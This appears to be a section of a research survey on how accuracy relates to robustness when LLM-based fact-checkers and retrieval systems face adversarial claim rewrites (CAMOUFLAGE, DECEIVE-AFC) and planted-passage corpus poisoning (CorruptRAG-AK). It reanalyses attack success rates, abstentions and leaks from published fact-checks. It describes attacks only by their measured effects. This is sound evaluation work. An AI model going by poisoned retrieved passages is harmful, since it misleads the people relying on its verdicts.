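Better retrieval can improve both baseline accuracy and robustness to adversarial inputs. If a retriever finds several good articles on a claim, the verdict is more likely to be right, and an adversarial rewrite that hides one article still leaves the others available.

In a factorial experiment by Pereira and colleagues, dense retrieval helped under attack, but this does not show that systems with high accuracy before an attack resist it better. Pereira and colleagues measured both accuracy and attack success with planted passages in the corpus. Dense retrieval raised correct answers by 9.8 points and lowered attack success by 7.3 points and withheld answers by 2.5 points. Each response was either correct, the attacker's answer or withheld, so a rise in correct answers had to come with a fall in at least one of the other two.

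An improvement can also raise accuracy without making a system more robust. Suppose a fact-checker judges 70 of 100 claims correctly, 60 of them on strong evidence and 10 on thin evidence, and an attack overturns every verdict based on thin evidence. The clean-conditioned ASR is 10/70, or 14%. With a new prompt, the fact-checker judges 15 more claims correctly, all on thin evidence. Accuracy rises to 85% and the ASR to 25/85, or 29%, while accuracy under attack stays at 60%.

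Bethany and colleagues similarly expect an attacker to need less rewording to change the verdict on a claim that the system only just judges correctly than on one that is obviously true or false, but they leave testing this to future work. If they are right, the attack success rate depends on how many correct verdicts were narrow, which accuracy does not measure.

### Estimating accuracy under attack

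Accuracy is still needed to work out how many verdicts will be right once the attack starts. If $A$ is the baseline accuracy, $s$ the clean-conditioned ASR and $g$ the share of initially wrong verdicts that the attack happens to correct, then accuracy under attack is

$$A' = A(1-s) + (1-A)\,g \;\approx\; A(1-s)$$

The approximation assumes that wrong verdicts stay wrong, so $g = 0$. It also assumes that both measurements use the same inputs and that every lost correct verdict counts as a success for the attacker.

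For the stand-in fact-checker that Ou and colleagues used to develop DECEIVE-AFC, the estimate is 90.5% × (1 − 0.366) = 57.4%, which matches the accuracy they report. The table applies the same calculation to the other fact-checkers. Bethany and colleagues do not report accuracy under attack, so the last column is blank for their systems.

| System | Attack | Accuracy before attack | ASR | Estimated accuracy under attack | Reported accuracy under attack |
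|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimBuster | CAMOUFLAGE | 61.0% | 97.0% | 1.8% | – |
| ICL | CAMOUFLAGE | 71.2% | 30.4% | 49.6% | – |
| Verifact | CAMOUFLAGE | 82.4% | 40.3% | 49.2% | – |
| Perplexity Sonar | CAMOUFLAGE | 86.2% | 20.0% | 69.0% | – |
| LEMMA | DECEIVE-AFC | 66.1% | 18.8% | 53.7% | 51.1% |
| HiSS | DECEIVE-AFC | 77.5% | 19.5% | 62.4% | 61.9% |
| DEFAME | DECEIVE-AFC | 78.7% | 31.4% | 54.0% | 53.7% |
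| Stand-in | DECEIVE-AFC | 90.5% | 36.6% | 57.4% | 57.4% |

Verifact was 11 points more accurate than ICL before the attack, but their estimated accuracy afterwards is about the same, at 49%. The estimate is close for HiSS and DEFAME but 2.6 points, or about 42 claims, too high for LEMMA. This may be because some rewrites changed LEMMA's verdict but failed the check on meaning, so they lowered its accuracy without counting as successful attacks.

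The formula also suggests that Ou and colleagues used different denominators to calculate ASR. They seem to have divided by only the correctly judged claims for DECEIVE-AFC, but by all claims for the simple character-level edits they ran for comparison. In all 11 cases, the ASR reported for these edits is within 1.2 points of the fall in accuracy. Replacing letters with digits and symbols, for example, lowered LEMMA's accuracy by 10.9 points, and the reported ASR is 12.1%. The fall in accuracy is 16% of LEMMA's original accuracy, compared with 23% for DECEIVE-AFC. DECEIVE-AFC's advantage over these edits is therefore somewhat smaller than the published rates suggest.

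The approximation fails when a change to the input pushes verdicts in one direction. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026) tested the language model Qwen3-14B on 2,554 claims from AVeriTeC without any evidence, before and after replacing the names in the claims with placeholders. The share of true claims it judged correctly fell from 42% to 13%, while the share of false claims it judged correctly rose from 85% to 94%, because it now called nearly every claim false. The model lost at least 13% of its correct verdicts, and for that loss the approximation gives an accuracy of 61.7%. Accuracy actually fell only from 71.0% to 67.8%, because many wrong verdicts on false claims became right. Removing names deletes information, so this was not a reworded-input attack, but any attack that makes a system return "false" more often would have the same effect.

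### What the correlation depends on

Across the four CAMOUFLAGE targets, the correlation between accuracy and ASR is about −0.84, where −1 would mean the points fall exactly on a downward line. With only four points, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would arise by chance about 16% of the time if the two were unrelated. Without ClaimBuster, the correlation weakens to about −0.25, because Verifact was more accurate than ICL but easier to fool.

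In the DECEIVE-AFC set, the correlation between accuracy and ASR has the opposite sign, about +0.61 over three systems. DEFAME had the highest accuracy and by far the highest ASR. Pooling the two sets would not help because they used different claims. The attacks also differed, since CAMOUFLAGE adapted its rewrites to each target, while DECEIVE-AFC adapted them only to the stand-in.

LEMMA's low ASR also overstates how well it withstood the attack. The DECEIVE-AFC test had almost equal numbers of true and false claims, so a system that always gave the same answer would score 50.2%. LEMMA's accuracy was 15.9 points above that level before the attack and fell by 15.0 points. DEFAME started 28.5 points above it and lost 25.0, while HiSS started 27.3 points above it and lost 15.6. Of the three systems, only HiSS still scored much higher under attack than a constant answer would, even though LEMMA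 had a slightly lower ASR.

### Always answering "false"

The CAMOUFLAGE test was much less balanced. About 85% of the statements in LIAR-New are false, though the share in the test's sample of 500 claims could differ a little, since Bethany and colleagues do not give the exact mix. A program that answered "false" every time, without reading any evidence, would beat ClaimBuster, ICL and Verifact on accuracy and come within the margin of error of Perplexity's 86.2%. It would also appear perfectly robust, with an ASR of zero, because no rewording could change its answer.

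It is harder to score well on macro F1 by always giving the same answer. For each label, precision (P) is the share of the system's verdicts with that label that are right, and recall (R) is the share of claims with that label that the system identifies. F1 combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$, and macro F1 is the average over the labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. Always answering "false" gives an F1 of 92% for false claims and zero for true ones, so the macro F1 is 46%. Verifact (65.1%) and Perplexity (68.9%) clearly did better than that, while ICL (55.0%) did only moderately better.

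The imbalance also keeps the attack success rate (ASR) low for systems that default to "false" when a rewrite hides the evidence. Bethany and colleagues report a single ASR for true and false claims, so an operator can't tell how much of a low ASR comes from using the evidence and how much from this default.

### Accuracy gained from published fact-checks

A system with live web search can also score well by finding an already published verdict on the claim. Most benchmark claims come from professional fact-checkers, whose articles are online. Ou and colleagues attribute the stand-in's 90.5% accuracy to this, since its underlying model, GPT-4o-search-preview, can often find a fact-check that quotes the exact claim and states whether it is true. They therefore do not regard the stand-in as a realistic fact-checker in its own right.

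In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims, using PolitiFact's six grades. Standard models answering from memory had a macro F1 of roughly 0.1 to 0.3. When the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's articles, including the verdicts, macro F1 rose by an average of 233%, and the best model, GPT-4o, reached 0.90. A score that high mostly measures how well the system finds the right summary and copies its verdict. Conditions for finding the right summary were ideal, because the query included the claim's original wording and the name of the person who made it.

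In the same study, web search alone brought only moderate gains, even though the articles were online and the models included GPT-4o-search-preview. This need not conflict with the 90.5% that Ou and colleagues report, because another organisation's fact-check may be enough to tell true from false but not to tell PolitiFact's "mostly false" from "half true".

Blocking the original article does not remove the problem, because several organisations may check the same claim and other sites repeat their verdicts, as *Credible, Unreliable or Leaked?* (2024) points out. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (2022) looked for such leaks by matching web addresses and typical phrases, but its filter also caught pages about related claims and general discussions of fake news. The evidence supplied with a dataset can also contain leaks. *Recon, Answer, Verify*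 (2025) describes 3,000 PolitiFact claims whose evidence sometimes includes the fact-checker's analysis or even the label.

After removing fact-checking sites from AVeriTeC's evidence, Lu and Setiawan found that allowing pages published after the claim still raised accuracy by 6.3 points, to 84.4%. They attribute 3.1 points of that gain to hindsight and the rest to the evidence lost when they kept only pages they could date to before the claim. The difference was negligible on a second dataset, QuanTemp++, where few pages were published after the claims.

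Rewording a claim can remove this advantage, but how much accuracy falls depends on what the system does when it finds no fact-check. Suppose a system finds a published fact-check for 60 of 100 claims and gets all of them right, then judges the other 40 from ordinary evidence with 75% accuracy, for a baseline accuracy of 90%. If rewording hides every fact-check and the system judges all 100 claims from ordinary evidence with the same 75% accuracy, the ASR is 15/90, or 17%. A second system that abstains whenever it finds no fact-check starts at 60% accuracy and falls to zero, so its ASR is 100%.

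In the same example, on new claims that nobody has checked yet, the first system is 75% accurate even without an attack, and the second gives no verdicts. Ou and colleagues do not report how often the stand-in lost a published fact-check, so its fall from 90.5% to 57.4% could come from losing fact-checks, misreading other evidence, or both.

### ClaimBuster's abstentions

ClaimBuster's scores on the original claims closely match those of the second system in that example. Bethany and colleagues report an accuracy of 61.0%, a macro precision of 66.0% and a macro recall of 40.1%. These numbers are consistent with an average over three labels, where the third, "not enough information", scores zero because no claim in the test has it. Bethany and colleagues instead interpret the low recall as a sign that ClaimBuster misses many true claims.

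On that reading, the precision for "true" and the precision for "false" add up to three times 66.0%, or 198%. Neither can exceed 100%, so each is at least 98%. Recall for the two labels averages 60.2%, and combining that with a precision of 98.9% gives an F1 of 74.8%. Two thirds of that is 49.9%, the macro F1 that Bethany and colleagues report. ClaimBuster was therefore probably right about 99% of the time when it gave a verdict, and abstained on about 190 of the 500 original claims.

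The system's low accuracy would then come almost entirely from gaps in its collection of fact-checks rather than from wrong verdicts. This also supports the earlier inference that many test claims closely matched a fact-check in the collection until rewording removed the match.

If accuracy counts only the claims on which a system gave a verdict, the correlation changes from −0.84 to +0.77. This calculation uses 99% for ClaimBuster and assumes that the other three systems always answered. Four systems are too few to make either figure reliable, but the reversal shows how much the apparent link between accuracy and robustness depends on how the study scored abstentions.

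### Equal accuracy under planted documents

Korn's experiment is a better test because the single-pass system, the agent loop and the recursive model used the same language model on the same questions, and their baseline accuracies were within one point of each other. Their attack success rates still differed by up to 58 points under CorruptRAG-AK, the stronger of his two attacks.

The approximation works well here too. It gives accuracies under attack of 16.7%, 51.9% and 69.2%, and the actual figures were 16.5%, 51.5% and 69.1%.

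The three systems were equally accurate partly because of how Korn chose the questions. He kept only those for which the retriever found a correct source, so all three systems scored close to the highest they could reach. On harder questions, the systems might differ in accuracy as well, and the test does not show whether the more accurate ones would be more robust.

The multi-agent debate system had a baseline accuracy of only 56.6%, but nearly all of the responses not counted as correct listed several answers or gave none. The table counts only responses that gave a single answer, as classified by Korn's judge model.

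| System | Settled on an answer, no attack | Correct among these | Settled on an answer, CorruptRAG-AK | Correct among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 95.5% | 96% | 89.1% | 19% |
| Agent loop | 94.7% | 98% | 80.8% | 64% |
| Recursive model | 98.3% | 93% | 98.3% | 70% |
| Multi-agent debate | 58.6% | 97% | 28.3% | 95% |

The debate system settled on an answer for little more than a quarter of the questions. On those questions, it was as accurate as the other systems when there was no attack and far more accurate under attack.

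Its clean-conditioned ASR of 45.5% does not reflect any of this. It is close to the agent's because Korn counted most undecided responses as successes. Responses with no answer did not count as successes, because a success required the attacker's answer to appear. When a correct answer turned into no answer, accuracy fell but the ASR did not rise. The approximation therefore overestimates the debate system's accuracy under attack, giving 30.8% instead of the actual 26.8%.

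The debate system's low baseline also changed which questions its ASR covered. The ASR included only questions that a system answered correctly without an attack, which left about 521 for the debate system and roughly 850 for each of the others. Those 521 may have been easier than average. When calculated over all 921 questions instead, the ASR was 51.9% for the debate system and 45.9% for the agent, which widens the gap between them from less than 2 points to 6.
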